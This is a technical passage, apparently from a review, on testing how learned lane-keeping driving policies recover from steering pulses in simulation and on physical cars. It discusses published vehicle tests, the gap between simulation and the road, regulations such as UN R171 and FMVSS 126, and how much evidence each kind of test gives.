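| Duration | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds | 0.1 and 0.6 seconds |
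| Timing | Random moments on straights and in steady bends | Entries to bends, and while the car is already correcting |

Changing one row at a time before combining them helps developers see what the training lacked. For example, a policy may recover from unfamiliar shapes but fail at bend entries. The retest should also include some of the training pulses, to distinguish a policy that never learned to handle them from one that did but fails on the held-back pulses. Some combinations, such as 1.25 degrees for 0.6 seconds, should be left out because no controller could handle them at this speed.

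The search for the worst moment for a disturbance must start afresh for each policy, because the moments that made the old policy fail may be harmless to the new one, which can have weaknesses elsewhere. Each policy also needs a new adversary. Ma and colleagues set a good example by using a new one for each finished policy.

If the robust policy trained for another million steps, the developers should also train the standard policy for another million steps with the old method, so that the comparison is fair. A third policy, trained with random pulses of the same size and frequency as the adversary's, would show whether training against the adversary helps more than training with random pulses.

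Developers should train each method with several seeds and report every resulting policy, not just the best. Suppose they train five policies with each method, and every robust policy has a higher recovery rate than every standard one. If the methods were equally good, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. With three policies per method, it would be 1 in 20.

Finally, every policy should drive the same routes without disturbances. The results should include lateral error, lane departures, steering effort and speed, because a policy can gain robustness by driving more slowly or steering constantly. If a new policy recovers from 95% of pulses instead of 85% but leaves its lane once an hour in ordinary driving, it is probably a worse lane keeper than the one it replaced.

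## Testing on physical vehicles

Passing a retest in a simulator shows only that a policy can recover a simulated car. Physical cars have steering delays, tyre behaviour and sensor errors that the simulator may leave out, so two policies that look equal in simulation can drive differently on a road. Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, trained lane-following policies for a small Duckietown robot with and without domain randomisation. In simulation, both policies stayed on the road for 60 seconds. On a matching physical track, the policy trained without domain randomisation lasted 45 seconds on average over six runs. The one trained with it lasted 54 seconds, but drove more than half of its distance outside its own lane. These runs included no steering disturbances, but a similar gap between simulated and physical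 performance could appear in recovery.

### Preparing the road, the driver and the car

The test needs a closed road with enough room for a failed recovery. The earlier formula for the largest lateral error gives the necessary width if t_r is the time the safety driver takes to notice the failure and steer. Suppose this takes 1.5 seconds, the driver corrects at 3 m/s² and the policy does nothing. After the 1-degree pulse from the worked example, the car would drift up to 0.6 m off-centre at 50 km/h and 2.9 m at 100 km/h. The faster test needs about 2 m of clear, paved surface beyond each lane line.

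A policy that steers the wrong way is more dangerous than one that does nothing. At 50 km/h, 3 degrees of steering in the wrong direction would move the car about 4 m sideways in 1.5 seconds. The software should therefore cap the policy's steering during the test. Testers should report the cap, because it can make a bad policy look better. They should start with low speeds and small pulses, and increase only one at a time.

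The safety driver should have no task except to take over when a run fails, so someone else should apply the disturbance. *HG-DAgger* (2018) describes a similar division of work on a physical car driven by a policy trained by imitation learning. A safety driver monitored the car at all times, while another person sent commands through a separate steering wheel and pedals. That person's job was to drive well, but the same equipment could also be used to apply disturbances.

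A nervous safety driver can lower the recovery rate by taking over before the policy has had time to correct the error. It helps to have a written rule, such as taking over when a front wheel crosses the lane line, and to keep the driver from knowing which controller is active. Testers should count takeovers earlier than the rule requires as failures, but report them separately. Even a hand resting on the steering wheel can affect the result, so the test equipment should record the driver's steering torque.

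The simplest way to disturb the steering is to turn the wheel by hand. Because the car's steering loop would resist, the person usually has to switch off the computer's control first and switch it back on afterwards. This override varies in size and length from run to run. If the person lets go before the computer takes over, the front tyres begin to straighten the wheel without any input from the policy. Software can avoid these problems by replacing the steering command for a set time at a marked place on the road.

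Tests at low speed usually need longer disturbances. Turning the example car by 5 degrees in 0.3 seconds at 20 km/h requires a road-wheel angle of about 8 degrees, or 120 degrees at a steering wheel with a 15-to-1 ratio. Nobody can turn a steering wheel that far and back in 0.3 seconds.

To score the run, the tester needs to know the car's position to within a few centimetres. Outdoors, RTK satellite positioning can usually provide this accuracy with corrections from a fixed base station. The measurement should be independent of the policy's own sensors. If the policy steers by the position signal used for scoring, an error in that signal can put the car off-centre without appearing in the results.

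Conditions also change during a day of testing. Ilie and colleagues note that battery level and tyre wear changed how their small car drove. If one controller does all its runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, such changes can be mistaken for a difference between the controllers. Alternating the controllers from run to run largely prevents this.

### Four hand-turned disturbances on an SUV

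The closest published test to this procedure appears in *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (2021). Researchers trained a policy in simulation to keep and change lanes, then installed it in a Changan CS55 SUV. They tested it on a 170 m road with two 3.5 m lanes and two speed bumps. A conventional controller held the speed at 20 km/h, so the policy only had to steer. RTK positioning and the car's own sensors measured the car's motion. The surrounding traffic was simulated.

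A person disturbed the steering four times. About 10 m into the drive, they turned the wheel about 50 degrees to the right, and the car moved towards the right-hand edge of the road. Once the computer took over again, the policy steered left and brought the car back. It also corrected two sharp turns of the wheel to the left. The other disturbance, the 35-degree turn described earlier, interrupted a lane change, which the policy then completed.

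The policy resumed control only after the person let go, so the test measured recovery after an override. It does not show how the policy would respond to an additive disturbance while still in control.

Including the steering-wheel angle in the policy's inputs probably helped, because the policy could detect a turned wheel before the car had rotated far. However, it can change that angle by at most 20 degrees per step, so straightening a wheel that is 50 degrees off takes at least three steps. The steering system added a delay of about 0.1 seconds.

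The disturbances were fairly mild. With a 15-to-1 steering ratio, turning the steering wheel 50 degrees turns the road wheels 3.3 degrees. At 20 km/h, this would give the example car a sideways acceleration of only about 0.7 m/s², and the car would take about 1.6 seconds to reach the lane line. At 100 km/h, the same angle would require more grip than the tyres have.

Four recoveries out of four are encouraging but weak evidence. Even if the four were independent, they would only support a recovery rate of at least 47%. They also all happened on the same short road, which takes about half a minute to drive at 20 km/h. The paper presents the recoveries in graphs and photographs but gives no criterion for what counts as a recovery.

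The test also had no baseline, and a simple conventional controller might have corrected all four disturbances too. At three minutes per run, including the drive back to the start, 59 runs would have taken only about three hours.

### Two disturbances during a left turn

Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control*, disturbed the same model of SUV at an intersection, using simulated traffic and signals for legal reasons. Their system plans several paths. A network trained by reinforcement learning estimates the penalty for following each path, and the system chooses the path with the lowest penalty. A learned policy then controls steering and acceleration along that path.

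As the car entered the intersection, a person turned the steering wheel from straight ahead to 100 degrees left. After the system regained control, it immediately steered right to correct the heading. Six seconds later, the person interrupted the turn by moving the wheel from 90 degrees left back to straight ahead. The system then steered 240 degrees left to finish the turn.

That second correction was possible because the car was moving slowly. With a 15-to-1 steering ratio, turning the steering wheel 240 degrees turns the road wheels 16 degrees. At about 25 km/h, a turn that tight already uses half the grip available on a dry road.

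It is hard to tell how much the policy contributed to these recoveries. A safety check predicts the car's motion over the next half-second and changes any command that would lead to a collision or take the car off the road. The system can also switch to a different path after a disturbance, which reduces the lateral error without steering. Testers of such a system should measure lateral error from a fixed path and record when the safety check changes a command.

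This test had no baseline either. In simulation, Guan and colleagues compared their system, which calculated each command in less than 10 milliseconds, with an MPC that took about a second. That MPC would have been too slow for a car that needs ten commands per second, but a PID or Stanley controller would have been fast enough.

Guan and colleagues also drove the left turn with random errors added to the policy's observations, once at each of seven noise levels. At the middle level, the error added to the car's observed distance from its path had a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the driving hardly changed. At higher levels, up to 10 cm, the steering and yaw rate varied more, but the car remained stable. This is useful evidence about sensor noise on a physical car, but weaker evidence about recovery, because the noise never pushed the car far from its path.

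### Offset starts on a Toyota Prius

A year earlier, Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues had compared how several learned policies recovered on a full-size car (*Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, 2020). They trained one with reinforcement learning in VISTA, a simulator that creates camera images from recordings of human driving. VISTA estimates the depth of a recorded scene and redraws it with the viewpoint shifted sideways by up to 1.5 m or rotated by up to 15 degrees. The reward depended only on how far the car drove before leaving its lane, so the policy received no direct reward for returning to the centre.

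The test car was a 2015 Toyota Prius V travelling at 20 km/h on rural roads that were not in the training data. A test driver intervened whenever the car left its lane. The reinforcement-learned policy needed no interventions in more than 10 km of driving. A model that learned to steer from the CARLA simulator but also trained on real images needed one about every 700 m.

In the recovery test, the researchers started the car off-centre or at an angle to the lane. They tested every model from each starting position at 15 locations, and counted a run as a success if the car returned to the lane centre within 5 seconds. On average, the reinforcement-learned policy recovered more than twice as often as the next best model.

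That model was trained by imitation learning and had nearly the same network as the reinforcement-learned policy. Its training included artificial side views that taught it to steer back. After sideways shifts, the reinforcement-learned policy beat it by only about 30%, so the advantage must have been larger after rotations.

Rotations were harder than sideways shifts for every model. At 20 km/h, a car that points 15 degrees away from its lane moves 1 m sideways in 0.7 seconds. In that time, the Prius's camera takes only about ten images.

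The test design has several strengths. Running the tests at 15 locations gives better evidence than 15 repeats at one place, and the main comparison used closely matched networks. The policy steered by camera, but the researchers measured the car's position by satellite, so an error in the policy's perception could not also distort the measurement. However, the recovery criterion has no stated limit on distance from the lane centre and no minimum time the car had to stay there, and the roads had no clearly marked lanes. With only 15 runs per starting position, one extra failure lowers the recovery rate by almost 7 percentage points.

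However, this was an offset-start test, not a steering-disturbance test, because nobody turned the wheels while the policy was driving.

### Skid recovery on a one-tenth-scale car

Before their 2026 tests, Ilie and colleagues fitted 29 parameters of their simulated car to recordings of the physical car and retrained the policy from scratch. In each run, the replayed commands described earlier made the car lose control, and then either the learned policy or a Stanley controller took over. They ran each controller 30 times from each starting state, compared with 15 times in the Prius test.

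With three starting states, this made 180 runs, but one run of the learned policy produced corrupted data, leaving 179. The table gives the median size of each starting value and the number of recoveries:

| Starting state | Speed | Sideslip | Yaw rate | Heading error | Learned policy | Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.9 m/s | 6° | 45° per second | 16° | 30 of 30 (100%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
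| Medium | 3.5 m/s | 19° | 92° per second | 0° | 28 of 29 (97%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Hard | 3.2 m/s | 28° | 120° per second | 36° | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. Even in the easy state, if the controllers were equally good, Stanley would have all nine failures in only about one in 1,000 such tests. As in the simulated comparison, though, part of the learned policy's advantage may come from its control of speed.

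The car received the same commands every time, but the middle half of its starting yaw rates in the easy state ranged from 14 to 100 degrees per second. The published summary combines both controllers' runs, so it doesn't show whether one happened to get harder starts. Testers can check this by reporting the starting states for each controller separately.

A motion-capture system with external cameras measured the car's position 200 times a second, but the yaw rates calculated from its data were clearly wrong in four runs, at more than 570 degrees per second. Ilie and colleagues left these runs out of the summary of starting states but kept them in the recovery rates. The same system supplied most of the policy's observations and the data for deciding whether the car had recovered, so the scoring was not independent of the policy's inputs. A policy that relied on the car's own sensors would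 have had noisier data. All runs followed a straight path, so they did not test recovery in bends.

The table brings together the four physical tests:

| Test | Scale | Speed | Disturbance | Runs | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Prius, 2020 | Full size | 20 km/h | None, offset starts | 15 per starting position and model | Imitation-learned and simulator-trained models | More than twice the recoveries of the next best model |
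| Changan SUV on a short road, 2021 | Full size | 20 km/h | Hand-turned overrides | 4 disturbances | None | All corrected |
| Changan SUV at an intersection, 2021 | Full size | Varied | Hand-turned overrides | 2 disturbances | None | Both corrected |
| Small racing car, 2026 | One-tenth | 12 to 14 km/h | Replayed commands that caused loss of control | 179 | Stanley | Policy 100%, 97% and 50%, Stanley 70%, 13% and 0% |

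In both SUV tests, someone disturbed the steering partway through the policy's drive, but neither test had a baseline. The tests on the Prius and the small car had baselines, but the policy took over only after the car was already in a bad state. None of the four tests combined a disturbance while the policy was driving with a baseline and a large number of runs.

### Full-size tests in 2025 and 2026

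In tests on full-size vehicles from 2025 and 2026, learned policies drove much farther and faster than the SUV did in 2021, but searches found no test from those years with a deliberate steering disturbance. In the two most detailed reports, the policy did not steer the physical car directly.

In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (2025), Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues drove a full-size car around a 1.9 km route on a closed test area at up to 40 km/h. A network trained to reproduce a reinforcement-learned policy steered a virtual car in a simple simulation that ran during the drive. A Stanley controller then steered the physical car along the virtual car's path. If the physical car fell too far behind, the virtual car waited for it.

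The physical car stayed within 10 cm of the virtual car's path after the start, with an average deviation of 2.9 cm. This is a good result for the Stanley controller, but the deviation is between the two cars, so it does not measure how well the policy followed the road.

A later version of the system drove 17.3 km with two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) used the same policy for both, on a 3 km track with obstacles, hairpin bends and off-road sections. The top speed was 33.6 km/h, and nobody had to intervene. On its last lap, the heavier vehicle stopped at a gap it had passed through earlier, probably because rain and darkness had affected its obstacle detection.

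The researchers also applied the policy's commands directly to the heavier vehicle, without the conventional controller. The vehicle sometimes swung strongly from side to side and reacted late, and in one run it failed at the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. The researchers attribute such failures to delays, friction and other effects missing from the simple car model used in training. The policy therefore needed the conventional controller to drive well.

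A steering pulse on either vehicle would mainly test the conventional Stanley controller. The pulse would push the physical car aside but not the virtual one. The policy observes the road from the virtual car's position, so it would have almost nothing to correct, and the Stanley controller would bring the physical car back. Someone who saw only the physical car's path could wrongly credit the policy with the recovery, as with the GPS rule in the CARLA tests.

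To test the policy itself, the tester could move the virtual car to the physical car's position and heading as soon as the pulse ends. The 2025 study suggests resetting the virtual car when the two cars drift too far apart. The tester should compare runs with and without the reset, because the conventional controller alone may recover better.

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a policy that instead learned while driving a physical vehicle, with a person taking over when necessary. By 80,000 training steps, the policy could complete its training route without help. It also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle. The takeovers during training resemble overrides, but the person was trying to correct the car's course, so the takeovers provide little evidence of how the policy would recover from a harmful steering input.

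Physical testing of learned controllers still has no settled protocol. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends stress-testing small racing cars by delaying sensor readings, adding position noise, slowing the control loop, changing friction and dropping sensor data. It also recommends plotting performance against the size of each change to expose fragile controllers. It does not list steering disturbances, but they could be tested the same way, by plotting recovery rate against pulse size.

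## Judging what a passed test says about a road car

A policy can recover from a steering pulse in a test and still let a road car leave its lane after the same pulse. Some differences between the test and the road make recovery harder and others make it easier, so a tester can't assume the result is slightly optimistic.

### Tyre grip, load and stability control

Less grip can make a policy look better. Take the earlier example of a 1-degree override at 100 km/h, with 0.2 seconds before the correction takes effect. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, similar to packed snow, the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at no more than 2.9 m/s² in either direction. If sliding tyres keep that force and the car does not spin, the largest lateral errors are:

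| Situation | Dry road | Friction coefficient of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.75 m | 0.44 m |
| Start of a right-hand bend with a radius of 400 m, pulse to the left | 1.75 m | 2.24 m |

On the straight road, the slippery surface weakens both the pulse and the correction, so the car drifts less. In the bend, following the lane uses 1.9 of the available 2.9 m/s², leaving only 1.0 m/s² for the correction. A tester who tried the slippery surface only on a straight road would wrongly conclude that it makes recovery easier.

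A friction coefficient also describes a tyre and a surface together, not the surface alone. Transport Canada's *Technical Standards Document No. 126, Revision 3* (2025), which reproduces the US stability-control rule as revised in 2022, requires a test surface with a coefficient of 1.02, up from 0.9 in the 2014 edition. The new figure is based on a different reference tyre, so it doesn't mean the newer surface has more grip. Ilie and colleagues put 3D-printed covers on their small car's tyres and drove it on smooth epoxy, so that it would lose control at low speed but stay controllable. Their recovery rates apply to that combination of tyre and surface.

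Load changes how far a given steering pulse turns the car. The US rule specifies at least three-quarters of a tank of fuel and 168 kg for the driver, equipment and ballast. Heavy luggage at the back usually reduces understeer. If the luggage raises the example car's characteristic speed from 100 to 130 km/h, the same pulse at 100 km/h turns the car about 26% further.

Electronic stability control can help a road car recover by braking individual wheels. The rule requires it to work at 20 km/h and above, unless the driver has switched it off. A policy that would pass on the road may fail in a simulator that lacks stability control. In a physical test with a large pulse, the tester may credit the policy with a recovery that the brakes helped produce, so the test log should include brake pressure at each wheel.

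### Steering delay and rate limits

After the 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h, the example car is drifting outwards at 1.5 m/s. Suppose that the simulated steering responds almost at once. On the physical car, a new command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the steering motor, and the motor takes another 0.2 seconds to turn the wheels:

| | Simulator | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the correction begins | 0.05 s | 0.30 s |
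| Drift during the delay | 0.07 m | 0.45 m |
| Shift during the pulse, plus the distance needed to stop the drift | 0.45 m | 0.45 m |
| Largest lateral error | 0.52 m | 0.90 m |

The car reaches the lane line at 0.85 m. The simulated car stays 0.33 m inside the line, while the physical car crosses it by 0.05 m.

A slow camera adds less than its full delay to the policy's response time, because the policy keeps receiving images during the override. But the policy's first command after the override is based on an old image, so it corrects for a smaller heading error than the car has by then.

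Delay can also reverse the ranking of two policies. In a simple model, each policy reduces the car's sideways speed s in proportion to what that speed was τ seconds earlier:

rate of change of s(t) = −k · s(t − τ)

The sideways speed decays only if k · τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. With almost no delay, a brisk policy with k at 6 per second removes the sideways speed twice as fast as a gentle one with k at 3. With a delay τ of 0.3 seconds, k · τ is 1.8 for the brisk policy and 0.9 for the gentle one. The brisk policy then makes the car swing wider with each correction, while the gentle one settles after some overshoot.

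Regulations can limit a correction too. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. It limits the rate of change of sideways acceleration to 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second, and normally limits the acceleration itself to 3 m/s². A correction that starts from straight wheels can therefore jump to 2.5 m/s² but cannot go higher for half a second. Under these limits, the example car stays in its lane only if the correction begins within 0.12 seconds of the pulse, instead of 0.27.

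### Camera views and position errors

A car drifting sideways at 1.5 m/s has a heading error of 3 degrees at 100 km/h but 16 degrees at 20 km/h, so the same drift produces different camera images at different speeds. A camera-based policy may therefore fail a slow test because the images are unlike its training data, yet handle the images at motorway speed. A policy that receives exact lateral and heading errors in a simulator does not have this problem, so its success is no evidence that a camera-based version would recover.

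If the position signal has a constant error of 0.3 m, the car settles 0.3 m to one side of the lane centre. The pulse that produced a peak error of 0.75 m on the straight road then produces 1.05 m in one direction and 0.45 m in the other, so the car leaves its lane only when the pulse pushes it towards the nearer line.

Small random errors do more harm when software calculates speeds from them. Suppose each measured position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the software compares positions 0.05 seconds apart. The error in sideways speed then has a standard deviation of

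√2 · 0.02 / 0.05 ≈ 0.57 m/s

This error is nearly twice the 0.3 m/s limit in the example recovery criterion, so a policy may steer to correct motion that isn't happening. Filtering the signal reduces the error but adds delay.

### Bends, traffic and the driver's hands

As the grip example shows, a controller that passes on a straight road can fail in a bend, and a wide recovery can end in a collision if another vehicle is close to the lane line. A passing lorry can also hide the lane markings from the camera just when the policy depends on them.

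A driver's hands on the wheel can help or hinder a policy's recovery from a steering disturbance. UN Regulation 171 requires a warning after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road, so someone is usually holding the wheel in normal use. Stiff arms resist a sudden turn of the wheel, which may make a policy look better than it would without a driver, but they also resist the policy's correction.

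A driver who tenses up when the wheel jerks might disconnect the policy, because the software may register the firm grip as an override. The regulation gives the driver's steering priority and limits the force needed to override the system to 50 newtons. A road-car test should therefore include runs with no hands on the wheel, a light grip and a firm grip.

A computer model of a driver may not be a good substitute for a person supervising the automation. Mai, Julius and Mishra (2024) compared how people steer when they are in control and when the automation is. They note that steering models predict people's steering well when people control the vehicle directly. Someone who is only supervising may react differently.

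### Checking the simulator against the car

The best way to find such differences is to give the simulator and the car the same steering pulse. With the policy switched off, testers apply the pulse to the car's steering and then hold the wheels straight. They repeat this several times, recording the command, wheel angle, speed, yaw rate and lateral error. For each run, they then start the simulated car in the measured initial state and replay the recorded steering.

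It helps to replay a recorded drive in the simulator twice, once using the steering command and once using the measured wheel angle. The first replay tests the whole simulated car, while the second leaves out the steering motor. If only the first differs from the recording, the model of the motor is probably wrong.

Yaw rate and lateral error reveal different mistakes in the simulation. If the simulated car turns 10% too little, its yaw rate and later drift are both about 10% too low. If it turns by the right amount but 0.1 seconds too late, its final heading is correct, but its lateral error is off by 0.15 m at 100 km/h. That matters when the car would clear the lane line by only 0.10 m.

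Ilie and colleagues fitted their simulator in a similar way, but used recordings of manual driving instead of pulses. They cut the recordings into 1.5-second windows. For each window, they started the simulated car from the measured initial state and replayed the recorded commands. A search program adjusted the 29 parameters to reduce the differences between the simulated and recorded speed, yaw rate, position and other measurements. They then checked the result on recordings that the search had not used.

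Short windows keep a small early error from growing until it dominates the comparison. But with so many parameters, the errors in two of them can cancel out. A slow steering motor and soft tyres both delay the car's rotation, and the small car had no steering-angle sensor to distinguish them. Pulses at several speeds can help separate the two, because the motor's delay stays the same while the effect of the tyres changes with speed.

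The US stability-control rule calculates sideways movement by integrating the measured sideways acceleration twice, which is unsuitable for a recovery test. A constant sensor error of 0.1 m/s² puts the result off by only 0.06 m over the 1.07 seconds that the rule needs, but by 1.25 m over a five-second recovery, so a recovery test needs a direct measurement of position. The rule's yaw-rate filter is worth copying because it removes fast vibrations without shifting the signal in time.

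Once the simulator matches the car, the tester should repeat the policy test with the measured delays and the expected range of friction. Ilie and colleagues varied the steering lag, the steering-rate and acceleration limits and four tyre parameters during training, typically by about 5% and never by more than 15%. They used the standard values for evaluation in simulation, which makes policies easier to compare. Predicting how a road car will behave requires varying the parameters in the test as well, and over a wider range, since a fall in the friction coefficient from 0.9 to 0.5 is a drop of 44%.

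Three delays, three friction levels and two loads make 18 versions of the car. If each version receives the same pulses, the tester can report the worst recovery rate as well as the average. A few dozen pulses on the physical car, with the policy steering, then show whether the prediction was right. UN Regulation 171 similarly requires manufacturers that submit simulated evidence to show that the simulation is valid for the scenario and that its results agree with physical tests.

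### What official tests require

The official test that most resembles a steering disturbance is the sine with dwell test in the US standard FMVSS 126. While the car coasts at 80 km/h, a machine turns the steering wheel one way and then the other, following a sine wave of 0.7 cycles per second. It holds the wheel at the second peak for half a second (the dwell), then returns it to straight. The whole movement takes about 1.9 seconds.

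NHTSA's yaw-rate limits restrict how fast the car rotates, not its heading, so a car could pass while pointing off the road. The test does not measure how well a driver or controller steers the car back on course.

UN Regulation 171 is more relevant to lane keeping. The system must detect failures that affect its safe operation and end its assistance safely, and the driver must be able to control any failure. The approval authority must simulate a failure in at least one unit by feeding it false signals. The authority could choose the steering unit, which would make the test similar to the one described here, but the regulation doesn't require this or set a recovery rate.

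The number of required runs is also small. The authority carries out each basic test twice and repeats it once if one run fails, and two successes are enough. If a system succeeds in a share p of runs, its chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

A system that succeeds in only 70% of runs would pass 78% of the time. The manufacturer must also document success in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. How much that proves depends on the number of runs. From nine successes in ten runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is at least about 61%.

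UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and its older text on EUR-Lex includes functions that correct the steering to keep the car in its lane. The version published by UNECE (2019) has separate annexes on the safety of complex electronic controls and on tests for automatic steering. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive without constant supervision but must hand control back to the driver or stop the car when they can't continue.

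ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is about the development process and does not set a driving test. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. The last rating is called controllability:

| Class | Share of drivers or other road users who can avoid harm |
|---|---|
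| C0 | Controllable in general |
| C1 | At least 99% |
| C2 | 90 to 99% |
| C3 | Less than 90% |

These classes describe people's ability to avoid harm. If 29 drivers in a row avoid harm after a steering fault, the result supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that at least 90% of drivers would. It doesn't show whether the policy would have recovered without them. If nobody is supervising the car, a developer can't count on a driver to make the hazard controllable.

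| Text | Steering faults | Driver override | Disturbed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Safety assessment of electronic controls | At any time, by deliberate action | No standard pulse |
| UN Regulation 157 | Hand control back or stop | By steering, above a threshold | No standard pulse |
| UN Regulation 171 | Must stay controllable, with at least one simulated failure | By steering, with at most 50 newtons | No standard pulse, but the authority may choose a steering fault |
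| FMVSS 126 | Warning light for stability-control faults | No requirement | A machine steers throughout the test |
| ISO 26262 | Hazard rating and safety measures | No fixed force | No standard manoeuvre |

None of the five requires a learned policy to reach a stated recovery rate after a steering pulse. They also don't require developers to train a policy with several random seeds or to reserve some disturbances for the final test.

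The rules are changing, however. The United Nations (2025) gave notice of amendments to Regulation 171, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a further proposal from April 2026. It would clarify the repeatability requirements for algorithms that don't follow fixed rules, which could affect learned policies. It would also let systems omit hands-on warnings on some roads at up to 130 km/h, which would make hands-off tests more relevant.

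The law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a US plan to revise FMVSS 126 for automated vehicles without manual controls, because the current text assumes a person is using a steering wheel. According to a listing from the Office of Management and Budget, there is still no uniform way to assess the safety of automated driving. NHTSA planned to ask for public comments in October 2026 on possible methods, a step that comes before any proposed rule.

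### A human yardstick

There is no official pass mark, so human drivers are a natural comparison. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues had 22 people steer a motion platform along narrow, medium and wide roads while random physical disturbances pushed them off course. The researchers measured the gain (size relative to the disturbance) and phase (timing) of the steering corrections at different frequencies.

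People who moved from narrow to wide roads kept steering in much the same way, although they could have used less effort on the wider road. Those who moved from wide to narrow roads also changed little. The order of the roads affected the timing of the corrections but not their gain. The researchers conclude that people steer mainly for robustness and give less weight to saving effort.

A tester could give a policy the same disturbances and compare its gain and phase with the human values. At a single frequency, a phase lag converts to a time lag:

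time lag = phase lag in degrees / (360 · frequency)

A phase lag of 90 degrees at 0.5 cycles per second is a delay of half a second. The tester could change the road width to see whether the policy takes more risks on a wide road.

The study compares steering styles and does not set a safety threshold. The disturbances never stopped, so it does not show how often or how quickly people recover from a single pulse. The participants also felt the platform move, whereas a camera-based policy may receive no motion signal. They were steering the whole time, unlike a driver who has to take over from an automated system.

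### Matching the claim to the evidence

Each result applies only to the trained policy and the version of the car that were tested. If the developer retrains the policy or changes the steering software, the tests need repeating. The table is meant for tests in which the tester chose the recovery criterion in advance and reports every run.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One simulated pulse | The policy can recover from this pulse in this simulator |
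| 299 independent simulated pulses, all recovered | The policy recovers from at least 99% of such pulses in this simulator, with 95% confidence |
| The same pulses given to a well-tuned baseline controller | The policy is better or worse than this baseline on these pulses |
| Pulses in a simulator checked against the car, over the measured delays and friction range | The car should recover within the range checked |
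| Repeated pulses on a small physical car | The policy can cope with the delays and noise of that small car |
| A few pulses on a full-size car | Recovery is possible on this car at the speed tested |
| 59 independent full-scale pulses at varied places, all recovered while the policy was steering | This car recovers from at least 95% of such pulses in the conditions tested, with 95% confidence |
| The same full-scale pulses given to a baseline controller | The policy is better or worse than this baseline on this car in the conditions tested |
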